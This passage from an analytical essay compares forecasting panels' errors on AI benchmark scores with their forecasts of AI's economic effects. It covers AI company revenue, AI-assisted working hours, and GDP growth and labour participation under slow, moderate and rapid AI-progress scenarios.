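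The measure is also rough. The 2025 figure lies inside the revised range for 2024, and small changes in the survey questions put to workers could change the result by more than a year of actual growth would.

The median expert expects the share to be 18% in 2030 and gives a 25% chance that it will be less than 9%. If the share kept growing from 5.7% at the rate the revised figures imply, it would reach about a quarter of working hours by 2030, and the panel's forecast would again be too low. Forecasters disagree about whether the share will keep growing that fast.

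### Revenue

Todd says superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. He doesn't name the survey, so the figure may not come from LEAP. He also doesn't say when they answered, which matters because a forecast made at the start of the year had twice as long to go wrong as one made in June.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), from late August, estimates that the two companies' revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. If the superforecasters answered around the new year, they expected revenue to triple. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so they would have been expecting growth to slow to its 2024 rate. The AI Digest respondents had also expected revenue to roughly triple in 2025.

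Much of the $105 billion rests on unnamed sources. Epoch AI compiles its revenue data from press reports as well as company statements. The largest part is the $65 billion that Reuters reported for Anthropic, citing a single source. The other $40 billion or so is OpenAI's. If the OpenAI figure is right, the total would be under $90 billion only if Anthropic's true figure were below $50 billion, which would make Reuters' figure at least 30% too high. In July, Axios (2026) published a higher estimate of about $120 billion, with Anthropic earning about 60% of it, based on data from the investment-research platform Funda. The two estimates may depend on some of the same leaks, so they provide little independent confirmation. Still, revenue had probably passed the superforecasters' figure by late summer.

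The forecast could still prove right, because annualised revenue can fall before the end of the year. If revenue stayed at $105 billion, the log ratio would be only +0.15. If it kept growing as fast as it did in the first eight months, it would end the year near $200 billion, and the log ratio would be about +0.8, larger than the AI Digest panel's error for 2025.

Exponential growth bias doesn't fully explain the low forecast. Epoch AI extrapolated the past growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic and estimated that they would reach equal revenue in August 2026, at about $43 billion each. The combined $86 billion is still less than the reported total. OpenAI was close to this trend, at about $40 billion, but Anthropic was far above it, at $65 billion. As in 2025, most of the surprise came from one company. A forecaster who handled compound growth correctly could still have been too low by failing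 to predict that Anthropic would grow even faster than before.

### Whether the economic errors are smaller

The table shows LEAP's test scores alongside the two economic results. Errors are expressed in log-odds for percentages and as log ratios for hours and dollars.

| Question | Median forecast | Latest result | Signed error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 19% to 32% (experts) | 40% | +0.35 to +1.05 | Closed |
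| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% in September 2026 | At least +1.65 | Open, but above the forecast |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% or 53% | At least +1.12 | Open, but above the forecast |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | −0.09 | Open |
| AI-assisted work, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% | +0.37 | Closed |
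| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $105bn in August 2026 | +0.15 | Open |

The economic errors are smaller than most of the benchmark errors so far, but several of the comparisons are unfair. The largest error is in a forecast for 2030, and forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant dates. The revenue error is small partly because the year isn't over.

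The fairest comparison is between FrontierMath and AI-assisted work at the end of 2025, since LEAP asked about both in the second half of that year. The FrontierMath error was between about one and nearly three times the size of the error on work. This roughly fits the view that errors shrink as questions get further from AI itself. If the wrong starting figure caused the whole error on work, it also fits the view that forecasters underestimate only benchmarks. Revenue is harder to reconcile with this second view, and if it reaches $200 billion, it will also be hard to argue that errors shrink from benchmarks to revenue.

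Dividing each error by the forecasters' own spread would show which result surprised them more. For work, the only published range available is for 2030, and its 25th percentile is half the median. People forecasting a few months ahead should have had a narrower range, and an error of +0.35 might then have been near its edge. Todd says 5.7% was inside his own interval. The superforecasters' revenue figure has no range, so the outcome can't be placed on a percentile scale.

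These results are also unlikely to be typical of the whole panel. The Forecasting Research Institute commented on LiveCodeBench Pro because the score had already passed the forecast, and Todd chose his examples for an article arguing that almost everyone underestimated AI, though he includes a few things people got right. At LEAP's launch, the Institute said that several questions would settle by the end of 2025 and that it would then assess the panel's accuracy. Its only full accuracy report so far seems to be on the XPT. A similar report on LEAP could show that the panel's forecasts of investment or electricity use were accurate, or too high.

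### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The public expected less than the experts on both kinds of question. For 2030, it forecast a score of 50% on FrontierMath, compared with the experts' 75%, and forecast that AI's share of working hours would be 10%, compared with their 18%. If that share passes 18%, the public will have made the larger error on both. The group that expected too little on the test also expected less AI at work, but one pair of groups is hardly enough to establish a rule. The public may know less about AI, which could lower both forecasts without any habit of underestimating growth.

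The ranking of experts and superforecasters is less stable. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of questions and more on 4%, with no statistically significant difference on the rest. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and superforecasters expected 8%. Drug discovery was the one subject on which superforecasters expected more progress. They thought AI-discovered drugs would earn 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and experts thought 25%. By spring 2026, superforecasters also expected slightly longer METR horizons than experts did, and expected them to reach eight hours two years sooner. Their median date for human-level AI, assuming that it arrives before 2100, was also earlier, 2047 instead of 2050. They still forecast slightly less data centre capacity than experts, 86 gigawatts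 against 92, though that difference could be chance.

Superforecasters may therefore have learned from their earlier errors on AI tests, or LEAP's questions may happen to cover tests on which they were more optimistic. Todd says that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. That fits the XPT results but not the time-horizon forecasts, where superforecasters had the highest median of the three groups. There is no expert revenue forecast to compare with the superforecasters' $90 billion, so it isn't clear which group was further off on revenue.

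LEAP has also repeated one of its first questions, and the answers give a hint about whether surprising test results change people's views of AI's wider effects. Panelists estimate how likely AI is to reach each level of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times, and by 0.07 among the public. The superforecasters' most common answer moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

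FrontierMath scores more than doubled between April and December 2025, which may have contributed to this change, but revenue and other events in those nine months may have contributed too. About 15% of panelists raised their forecast by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. If the test scores caused these changes, their effect was modest on average but varied widely among panelists.

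### Disputes over summaries of the panel

Wave 5 respondents forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, and the Institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that this description is misleading, because many superforecasters thought an early win would mean little.

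Some superforecasters had pointed out that their group's score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The test also has many questions on weather, sport and finance, where plentiful data helps an AI system. And the Institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually win by luck. The full report discusses these doubts in a passage that the blog post left out.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the idea that machines can't replace its forecasters. Its complaint is only partly fair, because the sentence it objects to immediately follows a statement that the significance of a win "is debated". But the superforecasters' reasons are relevant to whether benchmark forecasts predict economic ones. Someone who expects an early win because of how a test works has no reason to expect AI forecasters to earn more money. If the win came even earlier than 2028, that person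 would have been wrong about the test but might learn almost nothing about the market for forecasts.

Readers found a clearer mistake in LEAP's launch report. The panel had forecast what percentage of its own members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the average answers as the probabilities of those scenarios, including 23% for rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress and 49% would choose moderate progress would answer 23% for rapid progress while giving it almost no chance of being the most common choice. According to a comment below *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised both the report and the post after the objection. The answers can't be used to calculate how a change in expected AI progress would alter an economic forecast, because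 that requires actual probabilities for the scenarios.

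## Forecasts of growth and employment: how much they depend on forecasts of AI capability

LEAP's panel seems to have underestimated how fast AI improves. Nobody will know until 2030 whether such panels also underestimate AI's effect on growth and employment, but the survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that expecting faster AI progress would raise their growth forecasts very little. If the economists surveyed raised their probability of rapid AI progress from 14% to 50% and changed nothing else, their forecast of annual growth would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

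### The participants and the three scenarios

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those who didn't, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the underrepresented ones. This weighting can't correct for respondents whose views are unusual for their age and continent. Of the about 2,200 industry professionals on the contact list, 30 finished the survey. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, suggests that mainly the AI company employees who expected the least from AI had time to answer.

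The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a good assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. According to the instructions, the scenarios were about capability, and regulation or integration problems could delay real use.

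On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, for a 61.4% chance of at least moderate progress. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, AI experts 16.1% and the public 18.1%.

### Growth and participation in each scenario

Participants made one set of economic forecasts that included all their uncertainty about AI, labeled "overall" in the tables, and another set for each scenario. The first table shows median forecasts of average annual US GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049.

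| Group | 2030: overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 2050: overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

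The second table shows median forecasts of labour force participation at the start of 2030 and 2050. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | 2030: overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 2050: overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
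| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

A few of these figures differ slightly from the survey's charts, by at most 0.4 points.

The groups' growth forecasts for 2030 are close. Their forecasts for 2050 are also close under the slow scenario, but under the rapid scenario AI experts expect growth of 5.3% and economists 3.5%. According to Karger and colleagues, the last ten-year period in which US growth exceeded 3.5% was 1992 to 2001. If the growth rate moved steadily from the 2030 forecast to the 2050 one, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the economists' overall forecast.

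The economists forecast faster growth for 2025 to 2029 than most forecasters in government and finance. Their forecast is 2.5%, while eight of nine outside forecasts lie between 1.9% and 2.1% and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. They differ much more from official projections on labor force participation. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 62% in 2050, while the economists expect 58.3%. Their forecast rises only to 59.2% if AI progress is slow, so most of the gap has little to do with how fast AI improves.

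### Raising the probability of rapid progress

Multiplying each of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by the average probability of its scenario gives 2.47%, very close to their overall forecast:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

Now suppose that the low forecasts of test scores persuade them to give the rapid scenario 50%. If the other two scenarios share the remaining 50% in their old proportions, the slow one gets 22.4% and the moderate one 27.6%:

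0.224 × 2.0 + 0.276 × 2.6 + 0.500 × 3.3 = 2.82

The forecast of annual GDP growth rises by 0.35 percentage points. That would make GDP about 1.7% larger after five years, which is a lot of money but would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary economic upswing. The same change raises the growth forecast for 2050 by 0.38 points and lowers the forecast of labor force participation by 0.6 points for 2030 and 1.1 points for 2050.

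A jump to 50% is a drastic revision. The economists might more plausibly rule out slow progress because of test results, but learn little from them about robots or scientific research. If they did so and raised the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, rapid progress would have a probability of 23% and the growth forecast would be 2.76%. If they were certain of rapid progress, the forecast would be 3.3%, less than a percentage point above the original.

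These calculations are approximate because a weighted average of medians is generally neither the median nor the average of the combined forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid AI progress would lead to 3% growth with a probability of 60% and to 10% growth with a probability of 40%. The median is 3% but the average is 5.8%, and a calculation that uses 3% ignores the possibility of 10% growth. The medians can also come from different people, and those who think rapid progress is likely may expect more growth from it. For example, the weighted average of the AI experts' medians for 2050 is 3.7%, but their overall forecast is 3.0%.

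A comparison with LEAP suggests that low pass-through isn't an artefact of this arithmetic. LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist put the probability of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and the probability of slow progress at 25%, compared with 40%. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. The median forecast for 2050 was higher in LEAP, at 3.0% compared with 2.5%, but LEAP's economists also expected half a percentage point more growth in the rapid scenario itself, so their view of AI's speed explains only part of the difference. The two groups of economists also had different jobs and backgrounds.

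### What forecasters disagree about

Forecasters can differ on growth because they expect different AI capabilities or because they expect different economic effects from the same capabilities. Karger and colleagues separate these two causes with a variance decomposition, which splits the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts with different causes.

A growth figure can be simulated with three random draws. The first picks a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. The second picks a forecaster, favoring those who consider that scenario more likely. The third picks a growth rate from the range that forecaster gave for that scenario. Repeating this many times would produce a wide spread of growth rates. Part of the spread comes from differences in average growth between scenarios, and the rest from variation within each scenario. Each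 part can be divided further into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between them.

The method uses only two scenarios, rapid progress and slow or moderate progress, because participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues infer the range for the slow-or-moderate scenario and exclude participants whose answers imply an impossible range.

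Two hypothetical economists, Ann and Ben, disagree about the chance of rapid AI progress in one case and about its effect on growth in another. In the first case, Ann gives rapid progress a 30% chance and Ben gives it 10%, but both expect growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. In the second case, both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but Ann expects 5% with it and Ben expects 3%. In both cases, each growth forecast, with or without rapid progress, has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

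| Source of variance | They disagree about AI | They disagree about the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 0.20 |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | 1.64 | 1.84 |

The 0.04 arises because Ann and Ben are each 10 percentage points from their average probability, and growth differs by two points between the scenarios. This moves each forecast 0.2 points from the average, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. The 0.20 arises because each of them is one point from their average growth forecast for a scenario with a 20% chance.

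Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty, whose two parts in the table are 78.7% and 4.9% of the total. The rest is disagreement between economists, with 16.1% from disagreement within scenarios and 0.3% from disagreement over which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over what capable AI does to the economy, and much less over the pace of AI.

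The method exaggerates disagreement about economic effects relative to disagreement about AI capability. Ann's overall forecast is 2.6% and Ben's is 2.2% in both cases, so the two disagreements matter equally to the forecast a planner would use, but the decomposition makes the economic one look five times as large. This distortion grows as the probability of the rapid scenario falls.

The distortion isn't large enough to reverse the result, because about 10.5 percentage points of the 16.1% come from the combined slow and moderate scenario, which is so likely that the distortion there is small. However, this also means that roughly two-thirds of the measured disagreement is about growth without rapid AI progress. Economists can disagree about that because of trade policy, immigration or the risk of a recession, so the result doesn't show that they disagree mostly about AI's effects.

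Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Disagreement about the scenario makes up only 0.3% of the total because they don't think the scenario matters much to growth. Even if 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen, that share would have been only 5.1%.

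The decomposition can also be used to check the earlier reweighting, because it uses averages instead of medians. The variance between two scenarios is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of the rapid one and d is the gap in average growth. For 2030 this variance is 0.114, which is 5.1% of the total of 2.23. With p at 0.14, d is about one percentage point, so raising p by 0.36 adds about 0.35 points to growth, the same as before. For 2050 this method gives about 0.5 points, compared with 0.38 from medians. The 2050 figure may still be too low, because Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers don't dominate.

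### Cunningham's view, and the wording of the scenarios

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. He wrote that the "disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote. He drew on a different set of forecasts, the published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, which *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists with their assumptions. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year, assuming that it affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years. At the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year by assuming that AI can do every task within twenty years, and an Epoch AI model gives about 30%.

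Differences in assumptions about AI clearly explain much of that range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly traces it to three assumptions that can already be tested. But some forecasts on the list fit Cunningham's explanation less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula, read the evidence on each of its terms differently, and got 0.68 points, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. One of those terms is the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years, which Acemoglu puts at 23%. That share depends on wages and the cost of reorganising a business as well as on how good AI becomes, so it's hard to say whether a dispute about it concerns AI or economics.

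Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right about the forecasts they studied. People who publish estimates choose their own assumptions about how capable AI will be, and these range from slightly better than today to complete automation. The survey gave everyone the same three scenarios, and few participants held the most extreme views. If the most advanced scenario had described AI that could do all work, more of the disagreement might have been about whether such AI would arrive.

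The wording leaves room for hidden disagreement about AI in three places. One is the top scenario, which has no upper limit. One participant could imagine AI that barely qualifies and another could imagine AI far beyond that, and the decomposition would attribute the resulting difference in their growth forecasts to disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and that participants might picture different mixtures of software and robots. They think the effect was small because the participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

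Combining the slow and moderate scenarios counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about the economy, but the effect is small. Suppose half of the economists thought slow progress made up 20% of the combined scenario's probability and the other half thought 70%. If they all forecast growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, the two groups' forecasts for the combined scenario would differ by 0.3 percentage points, which would account for about 1% of the total variance.

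The largest gap in the wording is that the scenarios stop at 2030. Participants used them to forecast growth up to 2049, so they had to decide for themselves what AI would do after 2030. Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress 49%, moderate progress 48% and slow progress 3%, and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. He explains that he expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress. Many of the economists presumably didn't, and that is at least partly a disagreement about AI. By the survey's logic, however, nearly all of the difference between his 32% and the economists' 2.5% is about economics, because combining his probabilities with the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario gives only 3.1%.

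He finds it plausible that, for 2030, he and the median participant disagree mainly about how quickly businesses will adopt AI, as the survey's conclusion implies. So the finding is fairly reliable for growth up to 2030, a period the scenarios cover in full, but doubtful for 2050.

### Errors in the conditional forecasts

Correcting the probabilities assumes the economists are right about what would happen in each scenario. The next table keeps their forecasts for slow and moderate progress and varies the growth forecast for rapid progress. The highest value, 6.5%, is the median of the AI experts' 90th percentile forecasts for that scenario in 2030.

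| Growth if AI progress is rapid | Expected growth with rapid at 14% | Expected growth with rapid at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.35% | 2.42% |
| 3.3% (economists' forecast) | 2.47% | 2.82% |
| 6.5% | 2.91% | 4.42% |

If rapid AI progress would bring growth of 6.5%, economists who corrected only their forecasts of AI progress would raise their growth forecast from 2.47% to 2.82%, less than a fifth of the way to the correct figure of 4.42%. If rapid progress would bring growth of only 2.5%, the same correction would move their growth forecast in the wrong direction, because the correct figure would be 2.42%, slightly below their original forecast.

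We can use benchmark errors to choose between scenarios of AI progress, but they don't directly measure the accuracy of the economic forecasts made for each scenario. No participant has observed an economy with AI that surpasses people at most tasks, so there is no record of forecasts to check. The economists' wide ranges reflect this. Under rapid progress, their median 10th percentile for growth in 2045 to 2049 is 1.0%, and their median 90th percentile is 7.0%.

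Economists may not have thought hard about the rapid scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, Cunningham (2026) admits that after two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas". One economist's account is weak evidence about 69 others, who spent hours on the survey and had the scenario in front of them. But it illustrates a real risk with conditional forecasts, which is that a person can accept the scenario for the sake of the question and then forecast an economy that still looks mostly familiar.

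### Why the economists expect modest growth

The economists' most common explanation was delay. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, because businesses had to reorganise around them. They also expected AI to help some industries much more than others, so work that still needed people would hold back the rest. Others mentioned shortages of chips and power, the years it takes to build data centres, ageing populations, falling immigration and trade wars. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

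A shrinking workforce would offset part of the gain in productivity. For 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress, the economists expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year but GDP by only 3.5%. Someone who expected even more capable AI might forecast faster productivity growth but also expect more people to stop working, and so would raise their GDP forecast by less than their productivity forecast.

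One objection is that forecasters who predicted low test scores also had sensible reasons for expecting slow progress. Bayesian Investor thinks that participants relied too heavily on the most obvious historical averages and that many of their forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have anchored on historical data, because the survey displayed it prominently beside each question.

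Low forecasts of AI benchmark scores don't establish that economists' growth forecasts are too cautious, because the benchmark forecasters erred by expecting a trend to slow down, while the economists expect one to roughly continue. People who underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 also expected a fast trend to slow, and they would have done better by extending it. The economists' growth forecast of 2.5% is already slightly above the recent average of 2.4%, so extending the trend would have given a lower figure. Anyone who calls their forecast too cautious is predicting a break in a trend that computers and the internet hardly disturbed. That prediction may be right, but it needs evidence other than the benchmark errors.

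Slow adoption is a strong argument for expecting modest growth effects in 2030, but a much weaker one for 2050. If AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030 and businesses needed twenty years to adapt, the benefits should be large by the late 2040s. Yet the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. One of the economists suggested that adoption might be complete by 2045 and that growth would then fall back. This could happen with a technology that raises output once, but Bayesian Investor finds it implausible for AI, because AI that can replace workers would let the labour supply keep expanding.

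He also argues that adoption depends on how capable AI is. An established company may take years to change its routines, but a new company staffed mostly by AI would have few to change and could take the established company's customers. If so, an economist who underestimated AI's capability would also overestimate the delay in adoption, and the true pass-through would be larger than the survey implies. New companies would still need electricity, permits and buildings, so the argument is stronger for software and office work than for construction or health care.

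### Early outcomes

The survey's main forecasts are five-year averages or levels in 2030, so there is little evidence so far. Karger and colleagues report that labour force participation was 62.0% in February 2026, as the survey closed. It had fallen by 0.6 points since January 2025. A straight line from January 2025 to the economists' overall forecast for 2030 gives about 62.3% for February 2026, and a line to their forecast for rapid progress gives 61.9%. The actual rate is closer to the second line, but monthly figures vary by a few tenths of a point, and retirement or lower immigration could explain the fall.

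Young workers may be the first to show an effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% and still found no widespread job losses. The cause is uncertain, because a Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers used AI. Even a large effect on this group would barely change national labor force participation. It would also fit the economists' overall forecast that unemployment among people in their early twenties will rise from about 8% to 9.5% by 2030.

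Use of AI at work is ahead of the economists' expectations. They forecast that AI would assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, or 8.0% if progress was slow. Todd reports that the share was already 5.7% at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by only about 15% a year to match the overall forecast. Faster adoption would weaken the argument from delay, though workers can use AI for many hours without producing much more.

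Early evidence suggests that AI may already have reached the slow scenario's standard for software, more than four years early. In that scenario, AI can complete half of one-day freelance software jobs by the end of 2030. By May 2026, the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was already at least 16 hours. However, METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, and they don't test robotics.

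## Whether the same individuals make both errors

Every member of a panel can underestimate both test scores and economic effects without the two errors being correlated across members. Suppose four panelists underestimate a test score by 10, 10, 20 and 20 points, and revenue by 10%, 20%, 10% and 20%, respectively. All four were too low on both, but the size of a panelist's error on the test doesn't help predict the size of their error on revenue. If the errors were linked, planners could give more weight to the economic forecasts of people who had done well on benchmarks.

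Nobody seems to have published a correlation between individual forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks and their errors on AI's economic effects, though other published findings about individuals exist.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the XPT's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each quarter's estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

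This finding has little bearing on whether the same people make both benchmark and economic errors. The accuracy scores cover 38 questions on subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen, so a participant who badly underestimated language models could still finish in the top quarter. The scores also don't show whether anyone's forecasts were too low or too high. The beliefs compared with these scores can't be checked for accuracy yet. They also aren't economic forecasts, and someone might expect AI to double the growth rate while considering it perfectly safe.

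### Optimists and pessimists in the AI Digest survey

Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because this definition includes cost, the expected date is partly an economic forecast.

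However, the optimists' benchmark forecasts were no more accurate. Their mean score was −0.014 and the other group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores run from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. Higher forecasts presumably helped on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt on SWE-Bench Verified, where it was too high.

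Epoch AI's comparison leaves out revenue, so it doesn't show whether the optimists forecast it more accurately. The survey's organisers could easily check this. Of the 421 respondents, 380 answered the RE-Bench question and 317 answered the revenue question, so at least 276 answered both. But because there is only one revenue outcome, signed errors would only show whether people who forecast high benchmark scores also forecast high revenue.

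Ajeya Cotra's results are a small hint that accuracy on AI benchmarks may not carry over to economic forecasts. She finished third in the survey, but her revenue forecast was hardly better than the median.

### Forecasters whose errors ran in opposite directions

Todd's forecasts may prove too low for benchmarks and too high for revenue. As a LEAP panelist, he forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, far below the 94% and 53% that he says AI systems have already reached. In log-odds, the errors are +3.5 and +1.3. But he thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for "frontier revenue" at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

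The revenue error could still be small or change sign. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at this year's pace and reached about $200 billion, the log ratio would be −0.12. Frontier revenue could also include other companies' sales, which would bring the total closer to his forecast or above it.

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks and revenue. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the median expert's, though still too low, and his revenue forecast was more than twice what superforecasters expected from OpenAI and Anthropic. A correlation between people depends on how each person compares with the others, so including him would make the correlation between the two errors more positive. His case is therefore not evidence that the errors are unrelated, or that people who are too low on one tend to be too high on the other.

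The dates of his forecasts may also matter. Todd says he had corrected his early mistakes by the end of 2025, and he made the forecasts behind his two bad misses on tests before or around then. In spring 2026, he forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of the year, which seems on track. If he also made his revenue forecast after correcting those mistakes, the change in sign may reflect what he learned rather than a difference between tests and revenue.

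*AI 2027*, written by a small team, made a different pair of errors. It slightly overestimated the overall pace of AI progress, which Todd reports has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But it underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion (a log ratio of +0.54). The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario described what the team considered the single most likely course of events, which can differ from their median forecast. It does show that people can expect very fast AI progress and still underestimate how much customers will pay for it.

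### Growth forecasts and beliefs about the speed of AI

The growth survey comes closest to a direct test, even though its main outcomes are years away. Karger and colleagues split participants by whether they gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability. The table shows each half's median all-things-considered forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2030: rapid AI less likely | 2030: rapid AI more likely | 2050: rapid AI less likely | 2050: rapid AI more likely |
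|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

Economists who expected faster AI progress also expected slightly more economic growth. Among superforecasters there was no difference, and members of the public who expected faster progress expected less growth. The difference among economists is uncertain, since the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2030 runs from 2.0% to 2.9% for those who considered rapid AI progress less likely and from 2.0% to 3.0% for those who considered it more likely.

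Every forecast will be compared with the same actual growth, so the signed error of the median economist who doubted rapid AI progress will be 0.4 percentage points higher than that of the median economist who expected it. An economist's view of how fast AI will progress is therefore at best a weak guide to the error in their growth forecast. The main limitation is that the probability an economist gives to the rapid scenario is not a benchmark forecast.

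People's economic forecasts are more closely related to each other than to their benchmark forecasts. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 had a median forecast of 46.6% for labour force participation in 2050, compared with 58.0% for other economists. For superforecasters, the medians were 30.0% and 59.0%, though only ten of them were in the high-growth group. Some people seem to expect AI to transform the whole economy once it is capable enough, while others expect modest changes throughout. If so, a person's error on one economic question may predict their errors on other economic questions better than any benchmark error does.

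### Why one fast year counts for little

The overall pace of AI progress affects all the benchmark outcomes in a given period. Epoch AI notes that performance on FrontierMath and OSWorld is quite correlated with performance on the three coding-heavy benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability.

Suppose a panel's medians are correct, so that each of four outcomes has an even chance of being above its median. All four would be above their medians 1 time in 16 if the outcomes were independent, and 1 time in 2 if they moved together perfectly. The true probability is presumably somewhere in between. It would be 1 in 5 if the pace of AI accounted for half of the variation in each outcome and the outcomes followed bell curves.

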